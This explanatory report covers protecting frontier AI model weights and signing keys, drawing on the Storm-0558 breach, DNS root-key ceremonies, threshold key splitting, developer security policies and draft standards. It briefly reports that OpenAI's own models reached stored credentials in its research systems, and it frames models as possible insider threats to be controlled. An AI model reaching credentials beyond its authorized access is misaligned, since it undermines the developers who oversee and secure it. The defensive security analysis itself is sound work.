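The 2023 attack on Microsoft's email service shows how much damage one badly managed signing key can do. Storm-0558, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, used a stolen Microsoft key to forge login tokens, which are signed digital passes that a service accepts as proof that a user has logged in. The forged tokens let the group read people's email without their passwords. According to Industrial Cyber's *CSRB reports Microsoft Exchange breach by Storm-0558, urges security reforms*, the group reached the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns.

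Microsoft had created the key in 2016, and its systems still accepted it seven years later. According to The Stack's *Microsoft roasted by CSRB over security key theft*, Microsoft replaced such keys by hand and stopped in 2021, after a major cloud outage linked to the procedure. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how Microsoft checked tokens let it open business and government accounts too. Together, the key and the flaw gave the group access to almost any account on the service.

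The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board concludes in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the intrusion should never have happened. Help Net Security's *A “cascade” of errors let Chinese hackers into US government inboxes* (2024) reports that Microsoft still didn't know how the group had stolen the key when the review came out, so it is hard to say whether better storage would have prevented the theft. Retiring the key on time would have made it useless by 2023, regardless of how the group got it.

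The Cloud Security Alliance's *Automation is Key* supports Microsoft's later switch to automatic key replacement. This seems the right fix, since people put off a manual procedure that has already caused one outage. Replacement also requires every service to stop accepting the old key.

Forged logins could also defeat two-party authorization for model weights. If the approval software recognises employees by their login tokens, a thief with the token-signing key can pose as both the employee requesting access and the coworker approving it. A developer can avoid this by having each approver sign with a separate key on their own device.

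### The 2026 guidance on signing keys

The US government has since turned these lessons into recommendations for federal cloud systems. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025) appeared as a NIST draft in December 2025, and NIST and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued the final version in September 2026.

According to Biometric Update's *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*, the draft guidance required HSMs for signing in high-impact systems, where a breach could cause severe harm. The final version still requires isolation for this signing, but it allows protected execution environments, such as enclaves, and remote signing services as well as HSMs. This gives cloud companies more choice, although enclaves have the weaknesses described earlier.

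The draft also set maximum key lifetimes based on how many customers shared a system. The final version asks providers to choose and document a period based on risk. It recommends no more than 90 days of active signing for high-impact systems and less than a year for others. Under the 90-day limit, Microsoft would have stopped signing with its 2016 key by early 2017.

Services should also check who issued a token, which key signed it, which service it is for and whether it has expired. These checks address the mix-up between consumer and business accounts. Revocation is less dependable, because a service that checks tokens without contacting a central system may accept one that has been revoked. The guidance is voluntary unless a policy or contract makes it binding.

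A 90-day limit works best against spies who want to read email for years. A thief who wants model weights might need a forged login only for the few minutes it takes to obtain a data key. A developer should use much shorter lifetimes for access to weights and require separate approval for any unusual request.

### How the internet's root key works

The Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into network addresses, has used a combination of offline and online keys since 2010. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures so that computers can detect false answers. The signatures form a chain that begins with a single root key. IANA, a function of the internet-names organisation ICANN, keeps this key offline and uses it to sign online keys held by the company Verisign. According to Verisign's *Root Zone DNSSEC Operational Update*, the company signs the top level of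 the DNS every day with a key in a hardware security module (HSM).

IANA has two guarded sites, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California, each with spare equipment. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "crypto officers" to activate an HSM. These officers are volunteers from outside ICANN and Verisign, and each site has its own set. Each officer holds a metal key to a safe deposit box at the site, not a share of the root key. The box contains a smart card that helps activate the HSM. The public policy sets every card's PIN to 11223344, so the PIN adds almost no protection beyond the locks, cameras and people in the room.

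IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* shows that the officers usually meet four times a year. A typical ceremony takes three to four hours:

1. Beforehand, Verisign sends IANA a file of the public keys that need signatures for the next quarter.
2. At the site, the officers unlock their boxes and take out their cards.
3. They activate the HSM with three cards, inserted one at a time. At least three officers must stay for as long as it is active.
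4. The participants compare a hash of the file with the one Verisign expects, to make sure nobody has altered it.
5. The HSM signs the keys, and IANA sends the result to Verisign.
6. Staff deactivate the HSM and lock the equipment away, with storage media in numbered, tamper-evident bags.

IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) contains the script, computer logs and footage from three cameras for the ceremony in Culpeper on 12 November 2026. Anyone can therefore check what happened without having access to the key.

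One ceremony can cover a whole quarter because the HSM signs in advance. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains that Verisign's file divides the quarter into nine slots of about ten days, with a separate signature for each. Neighbouring signatures overlap by at least five days, so a short delay causes no gap. Each signature has a start date and an end date, and IANA's policy limits its validity to 21 days. Someone who stole the file in December would have to wait until late March to use a signature meant for then. The approvals in the Drift theft had no such limits on when they could be used.

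IANA invites more than three officers to each ceremony because flights are sometimes late, according to its *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives*. At the 10% absence rate used earlier, inviting five instead of three would cut the chance of missing a quorum from 27% to 0.86%. IANA also reserves the next day as a backup.

### Recovery shares

A fire or a hardware fault could disable every HSM, so IANA keeps encrypted backups of the root key at both sites. Another seven volunteers hold shares of the key that decrypts these backups, and any five can rebuild it. They keep their shares on smart cards away from the sites, for example in a bank. A thief would need both a backup and five of the cards to recover the root key this way.

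The recovery threshold is higher than the one for routine signing. The same illustrative rates as before (5% for compromise and 10% for absence) show the effect:

| Arrangement | Attacker gets enough holders | Quorum fails |
|---|---|---|
| 3-of-7, as for routine signing | 0.38% | 0.02% |
| 5-of-7, as for recovery | 0.0006% | 2.6% |

A quorum that meets every quarter must be easy to assemble. IANA expects to need the recovery shares only after a disaster, and they are stored in places it doesn't guard, so the higher threshold makes sense for them.

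A single event can still stop everyone from traveling. During the COVID-19 pandemic, ICANN had to make ceremonies remote-only. In April 2020, IANA signed keys for the next three quarters at one ceremony, and it did the same in February 2021. This made travel less urgent but meant guarding months of unused signatures.

### Changing the root key in 2026

Replacing an online key affects few people, but computers all over the world have the root key installed. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* gives the timetable for the latest change:

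- On 26 April 2024, IANA generated the new key.
- On 11 January 2025, it published the key so that computers could start to trust it.
- On 11 October 2026, the new key replaced the old one for signing.
- On 11 January 2027, IANA plans to revoke the old key.
- On 22 March 2027, it plans to remove the old key from the DNS.

The long overlap gives DNS resolvers, the computers that look up names for users, time to adopt the new key. A resolver that updates automatically must see the key for 30 days before trusting it. By July 2026, more than 95% of the resolvers that report their status had adopted it, according to ICANN.

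JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, relays ICANN's statement that the switch to a new key-signing key for the DNS root zone went as planned, although some systems had problems. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* cites a user's report that servers running older versions of Ubuntu could no longer look up signed domains, which left email undelivered. Another user found that a router recognised only the old key. IANA's November logs show that it also prepared signatures for reversing the change.

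IANA aims to change the root key every three years, but the old key signed for eight years. The pandemic delayed the change, and then a switch to new HSMs forced IANA to abandon a key it had generated in 2023 and make another. An AI developer that controls its own servers could change a root key much faster, but it would still have to find every machine that trusts the old key, including any on customers' premises. An occasional planned change is a good way to discover machines it has forgotten.

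IANA (2026) reported its sixteenth consecutive audit of the root key without exceptions. This is good evidence that staff can follow a demanding procedure for years, but weaker evidence that the procedure would defeat a state willing to spend $1 billion to steal the key.

### Lost and destroyed keys

IANA can't start using a new root key until backup copies have reached every site. If staff lose track of a copy on the way, they must treat the key as compromised. A developer could apply the same rules to a key before using it to encrypt the only copy of a finished model.

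Backups also need checking. Each year, IANA asks the recovery volunteers for a photograph of their share together with a secret phrase, to show that the picture is new. IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles* says the volunteers also travel to a ceremony every five years to test or update their cards. IANA plans to split the key again if more than one share goes missing, because a 5-of-7 key survives the loss of two shares but not three.

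If every copy of the root key disappeared, IANA would find out at the next ceremony at the latest. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025) says that the existing signatures would then last at least 33 days. IANA aims to publish a replacement key within 48 hours and must give network operators at least 30 days to install it, which leaves about one day to spare. Many operators would also have to install the new key by hand, because automatic replacement requires messages signed with the lost key.

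A developer can replace a lost signing key but not a lost decryption key. Extra backups are therefore more useful for decryption keys, even though each one gives a thief another target. For a signing key, a developer might reasonably keep fewer copies and accept the trouble of replacing the key if those are lost.

Old signing keys are dangerous as long as any system accepts them. IANA must wait 30 days after retiring a root key, then destroy it at the next ceremony at each site, and may not keep an archive copy. It deleted its first root key in 2019. Old hardware has to be destroyed too, and the objectives of IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) included destroying two HSMs at El Segundo.

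Destroying a decryption key makes everything encrypted with that key unreadable, which is a convenient way to delete an old model whose encrypted copies are scattered across many backups. This works only if no copy of the key survives and nobody has kept an unencrypted copy of the weights. Because destroying the key is irreversible, a developer should require a quorum and a waiting period, as it would for a large payment.

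### Emergency access

The crypto officers may have to travel to an emergency ceremony on 48 to 72 hours' notice. If too few can arrive before the current signatures expire, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) allows staff to drill open the safe deposit boxes, film the event and sign with the cards inside.

The officers therefore can't physically prevent IANA from using the root key, but their presence makes secret misuse much harder, and drilled boxes are difficult to hide. This arrangement is sensible for the DNS, where expired signatures could stop people worldwide from reaching websites.

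Locking an offline key in a safe would be a poor choice for a developer that wants protection from its own executives, who could declare an emergency and order someone to drill the safe open. Encrypting the key with a wrapping key split among outside holders would prevent this, but if too many shares were lost, nobody could recover the key.

Emergency powers are safer when they can only stop things. A developer could let one security officer suspend an online key or freeze a payment, and require a quorum to restore the key or release the money. A malicious officer could still cause an expensive outage, but the developer could recover from it.

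### Which keys can wait for a ceremony?

| What the key is for | How soon a developer needs it | Best arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a server that runs a model | Seconds | Networked HSM, with access certified by an offline root key |
| Restoring a recent checkpoint | Minutes | Networked HSM |
| Opening archived weights | Days | Offline key |
| Certifying online keys | Weeks, if planned | Offline root key |
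| Paying routine bills | Hours | Online key with a low spending limit |
| Releasing a fund's reserve | Days or weeks | Offline keys |

During training, a developer regularly saves checkpoints, each containing a complete copy of the weights, so that it doesn't have to start again after a hardware failure. Saving one every hour for 90 days produces 2,160 checkpoints, far too many to hold a key ceremony for each. The servers can encrypt each checkpoint's data key with the public half of an offline key, so they only need the private half to restore a checkpoint. If a run costs $50 million a month, waiting three days for key holders to travel would waste about $5 million.

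A developer could keep the last 24 checkpoints under online keys, move one a week to an archive under an offline key, and delete the rest. If each checkpoint had its own data key, a leaked data key would expose only that checkpoint. But the latest checkpoint is usually the most valuable, and it has to stay under an online key. The archive protects only older checkpoints, so the newest one relies on the enclaves, approval rules and bandwidth limits around the servers.

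Servers that run models need online keys because they restart too often for people to approve each key by hand. If 1,000 servers each restart once a month, about 33 need a key every day. The offline root key can sign the list of software allowed to receive the weights, since that list changes less often. But if someone finds a serious flaw in approved software, even an emergency signing ceremony two or three days later may be too late. A developer could give each key holder an offline signing device to keep nearby, so that a quorum could approve a fix within hours, but the holders would then sign outside the guarded room and without colleagues watching.

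As a compromise, Thiergart and colleagues propose in a draft that the most dangerous models be kept on a network with no connection to the outside world. Servers on that network can use a key stored there, but the key can't be reached from the internet. The network is intended for training and internal use, so a developer that also sells access to the model would need another arrangement for its customers.

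Fund reserves are the easiest case. The $500 million fund described earlier pays out only five times, so the holders can keep its keys offline between tranches. A separate working account with an online key can cover routine bills. Someone who took over the finance department's computers could empty the working account but would have to deceive the holders at a ceremony to reach the rest. By then, a supplier may well have called about an unpaid bill and alerted staff to the problem.

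## What controls do AI developers use today?

Most of the arrangements described so far are designs, or practices borrowed from banks and internet registries. AI developers publish much less about how they guard their own weights, partly because a detailed list of defences would help an attacker. Anthropic's public statements go back to 2023 and are detailed enough to show how its controls have changed and what it does not disclose.

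### Anthropic's approval system

In July 2023, Anthropic called for two-party control over every system used to develop, train, host or run frontier models. It was still introducing the practice internally, but thought even small AI companies could manage it. It suggested that governments start by requiring such controls from the AI and cloud companies they buy from. Many AI developers rent computers from those cloud companies, so a purchasing rule would affect much of the industry without a new law.

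By October 2024, Anthropic had a more specific plan, which it described as non-binding, for its next set of safeguards. Nobody would have permanent, high-level access to the weights, and researchers would get tools that let them work without touching the weights directly. The company would also plant fake weights as bait for intruders.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes what was in place when the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, is Anthropic's own standard for models that might help people with basic scientific training make weapons of mass destruction. The company had added more than 100 security controls. An employee who needs access to the weights now goes through these steps:

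1. The employee logs in with a physical security key.
2. They give a reason for the request.
3. A second person approves it at the time.
4. The access ends automatically after a limited period.

The physical security key is a login device, not a decryption key for the weights or a share of one. In its account, Anthropic mentions encryption but doesn't say who controls the decryption keys or how many administrators could change the approval rules. The main weakness of approval software is that one administrator might be able to bypass the second person's approval, and an outsider can't tell from this account whether that is possible at Anthropic.

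Anthropic also doesn't give the number of people who can approve a request, which greatly affects security. If any two eligible employees can together open the weights, the system works like a 2-of-n key, where n is the number of eligible employees. At the illustrative 5% chance of compromise per person used earlier, an attacker has a 2.3% chance of controlling at least two people out of five. The chance rises to 36% with 25 eligible people and 96% with 100. The attacker would still have to invent a plausible reason for the request and avoid notice in the logs. But a developer that lets a whole engineering department approve one another's requests gets little protection from an attacker who has time to target many of its members.

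Several other controls limit what software can do. Employees' computers run only approved programs, and changes to sensitive code need extra reviews and a cryptographic signature. Claude helps review routine changes, which saves engineers time. A person should still approve any change to the approval system, since a developer has to treat its own models as possible insider threats.

Anthropic described its outbound bandwidth limits as preliminary. It expected them to become low enough "over time" to make undetected theft very difficult, which implies that they weren't low enough in May 2025. Work on the limits had already forced the company to find out how data left its systems. Anthropic also said it was still reducing exceptions to its controls and ways of bypassing them. It didn't say how many there were or whether any gave access to the weights.

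### Whom the standard leaves out

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard is meant to stop most attackers, including criminal gangs, terrorist groups and corporate spies. It isn't meant to stop states that specifically target Anthropic, the ten or so other groups with comparable resources, or some of Anthropic's own employees.

The standard distinguishes "basic" insiders from "sophisticated" ones by their access, not their skill. A basic insider has no access to systems that process the weights. A sophisticated insider has permanent access or can request temporary access, so an ordinary engineer who can ask a colleague to approve a request is in this group. The standard doesn't cover sophisticated insiders.

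Anthropic could therefore meet the ASL-3 standard even if a determined engineer with access through the two-party system could take the weights. The system still makes theft harder for such engineers, because they need a colleague's approval and leave a record.

Until May 2025, Anthropic's policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic widened the exclusion on 14 May, the same month it activated ASL-3, and called the revision minor. The change was significant because it removed a class of employees from the standard shortly before the company had to meet it. When Anthropic announced the new protections, it said it would keep working on defences against more sophisticated insiders.

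ASL-3 is also easy to confuse with RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3). SL3 requires protection against insiders with real access, so a company can meet ASL-3 without meeting SL3.

Some critics doubted that Anthropic met even its own standard at partner companies whose machines process the weights. An Anthropic employee doubted that thousands of people at those companies had authorized access to the weights. One critic replied that almost nobody there did, and that what mattered was how many people had physical or digital access to the machines. The employee thought that ASL-3 covered attacks by partner staff who could reach the machines but had no permission to open the weights, and that Anthropic was highly protected against them. The employee called this a personal impression and said they didn't know every detail of how Anthropic had checked its partners' security.

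The dispute is over whether "access" means permission or ability. The policy defines a sophisticated insider by access to the systems. Read literally, that could exclude a technician who can open the server cabinet, which would make the standard easier for Anthropic to meet but less protective. The employee's reading includes the technician, and Anthropic's compliance then depends on its partners' defences. Anthropic requires those partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders, but the public can't check how well they work. Anthropic hasn't published enough to show that it kept its commitment, though the critics haven't shown a breach.

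### Anthropic's policy in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The version that took effect on 8 July 2026 separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It recommends that the industry adopt security roughly equal to RAND's SL4 once models can replace the rare experts needed to design new biological or chemical weapons, or can automate AI research.

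Anthropic doesn't promise to reach SL4 unilaterally. It argues that if a careful developer stops to improve its security while others carry on, the least careful developers will set the pace. Some of its commitments apply only if it is confident that competitors are doing the same. This argument is reasonable for pausing development, but it is a weaker excuse for delaying measures that barely slow a company down, such as splitting the keys to archived weights.

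Anthropic also recommends that, once AI can automate research, developers have controls that stop even the most privileged insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around rules on how staff may use the models. A system run by the chief executive's subordinates probably wouldn't do this well. Splitting a key among people who don't all report to the chief executive would be a better fit, but it isn't part of the recommendation.

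Anthropic publishes its plans in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals with dates. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research organisation, notes that Anthropic calls these goals "no hard commitments", although it says that missing them would reflect poorly on the company. The main security goal is to complete a "strong majority" of a list of improvements by 1 July 2027. Parts of the public roadmap are redacted, but Anthropic's employees and board can read them.

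The roadmap's updates show that isolation has been hard. In May 2026, Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, and postponed the first phase of a project to test them. In October it reported that it had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security practices, mostly to measure how much those practices would slow people down, but hadn't built physical security to match. It had begun to introduce some of the controls it would need, and planned to run models for use in isolated environments "in the near future".

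Anthropic also thinks its models could fully automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. If that happens, the models that most need protection will exist months before the July deadline for the company's main security improvements.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has described controls similar to Anthropic's. In a June 2024 post about its research infrastructure, it said that access to storage containing model weights required approval from more than one party and expired after a set time. It also said that it restricted which internet addresses its research systems could contact. The post is more than two years old, so these controls may have changed.

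Google's Frontier Safety Framework matches dangerous capabilities to RAND's security levels (SLs). The 2025 versions recommended roughly SL2 for several capabilities and up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. From these recommendations, the public can learn which attackers Google thinks developers should be able to resist, but not who at Google can access the weights.

Neither company's document describes a key split among several holders, though a developer might split its keys without disclosing it. Security is a poor reason to withhold a threshold such as 3-of-5, because it gives an attacker little information as long as the holders' names stay secret.

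In its 2026 work on protecting research ideas, RAND said that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures it recommends at the lower levels. This is a guess, and it concerns research ideas more than weights.

### RAND's controls for Level 3

RAND's 2024 report ranked attackers and suggested defences, but it didn't give developers a full checklist. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) proposes 262 controls against 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. The controls are designed to protect weights from organized cybercrime and insiders, and RAND thinks a developer could phase them in over six to 12 months.

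That works out at five to ten controls a week. Some may take an afternoon and others may require a new network, so the total is a poor measure of effort. It also can't be compared directly with Anthropic's "more than 100" controls, because one organisation may count as five controls what another counts as one.

RAND adapted the controls from NIST's SP 800-53, a catalogue that many organisations with high security needs already use. The catalogue's entries have blanks for each organisation to fill in. The entry on dual authorization, for example, requires two people to approve certain commands and actions, but each organisation decides which ones. One company could apply it to every decryption of the weights and another only to deleting backups, and both could say they had dual authorization. A standard for AI developers is therefore most useful where it specifies what goes in those blanks.

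NIST is preparing similar guidance. Its additions to the catalogue will address AI developers, among other groups, but organisations don't have to use them (NIST, 2025). RAND's controls are also only a proposal, so a developer can ignore both without breaking any rule.

### The draft standard for Level 5

The Level 5 draft of March 2026 is for developers whose models are close to automating AI research. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project whose contributors include senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI. The acknowledgments name these staff, but that doesn't mean they endorse the draft or that their companies follow it. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to reach Level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. This first version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings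 and chips.

The draft sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels, with custodians, who have the closest access to the weights, at the top. Any operation on a protected model's weights needs two authorized people, at least one of them a custodian, which leaves an attacker fewer pairs to target. Suppose 25 people can approve requests and five of them are custodians. At the same 5% rate as before, the custodian rule lowers the chance that an attacker controls a suitable pair from 36% to 15%. That risk is still far too high, and cutting the total number of approvers would help more.

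The draft doesn't set the number of custodians, and it accepts an approval workflow instead of split knowledge. The NIST text it builds on suggests rotating the two approvers' duties so that the same pair can't get into the habit of approving each other's requests.

Protected models would stay inside "weight enclaves", which are isolated networks, each within a single building. These differ from the processor enclaves described earlier. A weight enclave would contain everything that needs direct access to the weights, including the machines that train and run the models. Staff could install only tested and signed software there, and couldn't write and run code interactively. A larger network around the enclaves would give researchers more freedom, but it wouldn't be connected to the internet either.

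Two authorized people would also have to be physically present in the secure areas at all times. Only custodians could enter without an escort, and even staff at the second-highest level would need a custodian with them. The rooms would have interlocking entrance doors and shielding against stray radio signals, and nobody could bring in a wireless device.

Each AI accelerator in an enclave would also have to keep its keys in a separate secure component that the host computer couldn't read. Some of the hardware features the draft requires aren't yet available in commercial chips.

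| | Anthropic's published account | Level 5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for access to weights | A second person, for a limited time | Two people, at least one of them a custodian |
| Split key | Not described | Optional, as an alternative to an approval workflow |
| Isolated networks | Prototypes in October 2026 | Required |
| Outbound bandwidth limit | Preliminary in May 2025 | Required, enforced by hardware |
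| Insiders with access to weights | Outside the ASL-3 standard | A central threat |

*The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology's description of a project it houses, states that current best practices at frontier developers do not reach Level 5. It predicts that, without a change of course, AI will automate research before any developer reaches that level.

A different RAND team is more optimistic about the narrower problem of securing sites that only run finished models. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built Level 5 sites, mainly for national security and emergency response. The design includes data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction, and the team thinks such a site could be built now with proven technology. The two views are compatible because a site that runs one finished model can use a small, fixed set of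 programs, while a research company changes its code every day and needs many people to work with the weights.

### What outsiders can check

Anthropic has several security certifications that required outside audits, including ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Outside experts also reviewed an early design of its ASL-3 controls and, according to Anthropic, made important suggestions, which the company's account doesn't describe. A certificate is good evidence that a company has a working security programme, but much weaker evidence that two specific people must cooperate before anyone can read the weights.

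Anthropic gave METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, an unredacted copy of its report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. The report includes a section on the security of the weights. A reviewer who reads a company's full account of its controls can find gaps in its reasoning, but an auditor would have to test the controls to learn whether they work.

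The Level 5 draft doesn't solve this problem, because it lets a company's chief security officer or site manager certify that the company's own buildings meet the standard. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question how much assurance private self-certification gives compared with government approval. It probably doesn't give much for a standard meant to stop the world's most capable spies, because the person who signs the certificate works for the company that wants it and may have no way of knowing what a hostile state can do.

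Incidents provide some of the best evidence, although companies usually choose how much to reveal. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one from a 2026 Anthropic risk report. A few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an API key, which is a password that lets software use a model. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. (This may be the same incident as the Mythos leak described earlier, since both came to light in April.)

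Nobody took any weights, and Anthropic contained the problem quickly, within 90 minutes of learning about it. But the route had been open for several weeks, and the company found out from an outsider's tip. An attacker would need much less than several weeks to copy weights unless the bandwidth limits were very low. The incident provides little evidence about the two-party system for weights, since the contractors never got that far. It does suggest that Anthropic's monitoring missed misuse of a valuable model. Slow detection would undermine bandwidth limits too, because they only delay an attacker so that somebody has time to notice.

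An approval system depends on intruders being unable to easily collect other people's credentials. OpenAI's July 2026 incident raises a concern about this, because the intruders were the company's own models and they reached credentials stored in its research systems.

### The cost to research speed

Developers' main objection to stricter controls is that they slow research. Two-party authorization would slow it only slightly. If 500 researchers each request access to the weights twice a week, and each request takes ten minutes of waiting and five minutes of a colleague's time, the requests use 250 hours a week, or 1.25% of the researchers' time in a 40-hour week. Better tools could reduce the delay further by letting most researchers work without direct access to the weights.

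Isolation is far more burdensome. Researchers would lose internet access, and those working with weights couldn't quickly test a few lines of code. Developers that spread one training run across several sites might have to stop. Keeping two people in a single secure room around the clock takes 336 staff hours a week, which is more than eight full-time jobs. No developer has published a measurement of the overall slowdown, so Anthropic's tests of its prototypes could be very useful to other companies if it releases the results.

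A rough calculation with invented figures shows why such a measurement would be useful. If isolation slowed a $1 billion research programme by 20%, it would cost about $200 million a year. If a theft would cost the company $10 billion, isolation would be worth the expense only if it cut the annual chance of theft by more than two percentage points. A company that puts its annual risk at 1% would therefore decide against isolation, which helps to explain why companies hesitate.

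The same figures might give a different answer for the public, because other people would bear most of the harm if the stolen model helped someone carry out a serious attack. With a total loss of $100 billion, isolation would be worthwhile even if it cut the risk by only 0.2 percentage points. A company that considers only its own losses will therefore buy too little security, and competition makes this worse. This favors binding rules over waiting for every competitor to volunteer.

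The Task Force's plan lets developers prepare now and accept the slowdown only when they need to. Choosing when to switch is difficult because intruders can stay hidden for years, so a developer that waits until its models are clearly dangerous may isolate weights that somebody has already copied. The switch would also take up to six months, and a model could improve considerably in that time.

Developers can improve their key management before settling this question. Splitting the key to archived weights would hardly affect research, because staff rarely open the archive. Requiring several signatures to change the approval rules would affect only a few administrators. Cutting the number of people who can approve access might add a short wait at night or on holidays. These measures would make it much harder for one employee or executive to take the weights, and they would disrupt work far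 less than isolation would. They wouldn't stop a state that had taken control of the servers running a model.

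## What can an observer do who can watch but not act?

A developer that adopts these measures still has to show that its staff and leaders follow them. One way is to let someone outside the approval process watch it. Such a "non-executing observer" can see requests, approvals and logs, but holds no key share and can't start or complete an action. The term doesn't appear to be established in security or law.

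The witnesses at the internet's root key ceremonies come close to being pure observers. So does the enforcer in the trust arrangement described earlier, although an enforcer who can replace a trustee does more than watch. *Multisig Purpose Trusts* (2025), a guide by the law firm Walkers, advises stating a trust's purposes clearly enough for the trustees and enforcer to understand their duties. An observer of a key system also needs written rules, because without them nobody can tell whether an approval was improper.

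### Four levels of power

| Power | What the observer can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reading logs afterwards | Find a wrongful approval days or months later | The weights or money may be gone |
| Seeing requests live | Notice a problem while there is time to act | Somebody else has to act |
| Raising an alarm | Oblige named people to investigate and reply by a deadline | They can reply and carry on |
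| Delaying or vetoing | Stop an action, briefly or for good | The observer becomes a target and a possible bottleneck |

An observer who can veto a decision takes part in making it, unlike one who can only raise an alarm and leave the decision to the key holders. Suppose a 3-of-5 payment also needs the observer's consent. At the illustrative rates used earlier, the attacker's chance of success falls from 0.12% to 0.006%, because they must also compromise the observer. But the chance that an honest payment stalls rises from 0.86% to 10.8%. Requiring a sixth key holder's signature on every payment would have the same effect.

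A right to object within 72 hours causes fewer delays, because the payment still goes ahead if the observer is on holiday. However, an attacker can defeat it by cutting off the observer's information, and someone who steals the observer's login can block every payment. An observer who can repeatedly delay the same request has a veto in practice. A developer can avoid this by allowing only one short delay per request.

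### View-only access

View-only access is easy to set up on a public ledger. Bittensor lets anyone look up a multisig account's balance and pending orders without a key. An observer can add the account as a "watch-only" wallet, which contains a public key and no secrets, and run a script that checks for new orders. Only the person who opened an order can cancel it, so the observer can't interfere.

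A fund that uses a new address for every payment is harder to follow. Many bitcoin wallets solve this with an extended public key, which combines an ordinary public key with a second number called a chain code. Hashing these together with an address's position in the list gives an offset for that address. Take the earlier private key, 7, and its public key, 72, and suppose the offset for the first address is 5:

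- The owner adds the offset to the private key: 7 + 5 = 12. This is the new address's private key.
- The observer calculates 72 × 8⁵ = 81 modulo 103. This is the new address's public key.

The two match, because 8¹² is also 81 modulo 103. The observer can find every address this way without learning either private key, 7 or 12. But a thief who has the extended public key and steals one address's private key can subtract the offset (12 − 5 = 7) to get the key to every address. The developer should therefore keep the extended public key confidential and use a different one for each fund.

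An observer can see an account but not sign for it, while a signer can often do both. According to Bitkey's *Chain Code Delegation* (2025), an outside company that holds one key to a joint account has traditionally also been able to see the account's balance and history. Tan's *Chain Code Delegation* (2025) proposes withholding the chain code from such a company and giving it only the offsets it needs to sign, so that it can sign without seeing the whole account.

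Read-only access is fairly safe for a bank account but dangerous for weights, because anyone who can read the weights can copy them. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defence think tank RUSI, rates the risk of model theft as high when outsiders can read a model's internals and medium when they can change them. In 2023, Meta gave approved outside researchers copies of its LLaMA model, and the full weights ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. An observer should see which weights somebody opened, where and when, but never the weights themselves.

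### Logs that reveal tampering

Reading a log afterwards is useful only if nobody has secretly edited it. In an append-only log, staff can add entries but not change or delete old ones. Software can enforce this, but an administrator may be able to bypass it. Linking the entries with hashes makes changes detectable.

Each entry's hash depends on that entry and on the hash before it. As a toy version, multiply the previous hash by 31, add the payment in millions of dollars, and keep the last three digits. With a starting value of 7, three payments give:

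| Payment | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 31 × 7 + 20 = 237 | 237 |
| $85 million | 31 × 237 + 85 = 7,432 | 432 |
| $10 million | 31 × 432 + 10 = 13,402 | 402 |

Suppose someone hides $50 million by changing the second payment to $35 million. The calculation now gives 7,382, or 382, which doesn't match the recorded 432. A careful forger would replace 432 with 382 and recalculate the last hash, which becomes 852. The edited log is then consistent, but an observer who saved the original last hash, 402, can see that somebody has rewritten it. (It would be easy to find another payment with the same toy hash, but nobody knows how to do this with a good modern hash function.)

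The links therefore protect the log only if someone outside the administrators' control keeps a recent hash. A hash is only 32 bytes, so the software can send one to the observer every minute. Administrators can still change anything logged since the last hash was sent. An administrator could also keep two versions of the log and show each to a different observer, but the observers would discover this by comparing hashes.

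The observer can use a saved hash to prove that the log has changed, but not to recover what it used to contain. That requires a copy of the entries on a machine that the developer's administrators can't reach. Even a full copy won't show an action that nobody logged, so the observer should also compare records from separate systems, such as the approval software and the hardware security module (HSM), or the payment system and the bank.

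### Alerts that people will read

No one can read every log entry at a large company, so software has to pick out the suspicious ones. It could flag unusual behaviour, such as a request at 3 a.m., but most unusual behaviour is innocent. In the earlier example, 500 researchers each request access twice a week, making 10,000 requests over ten weeks. Suppose one of these is malicious. If an alert catches 90% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, the observer gets about 100 false alarms and has a 90% chance of getting one real alert. Because fewer than one alert in 100 is genuine, the observer may soon stop taking them seriously.

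It's better to start with alerts for events that the written policy forbids, such as an HSM releasing a key without a matching approval, a person approving their own request from a second account, or a rule change with too few signatures. These alerts should be rare enough for someone to investigate every one.

### A request for weights

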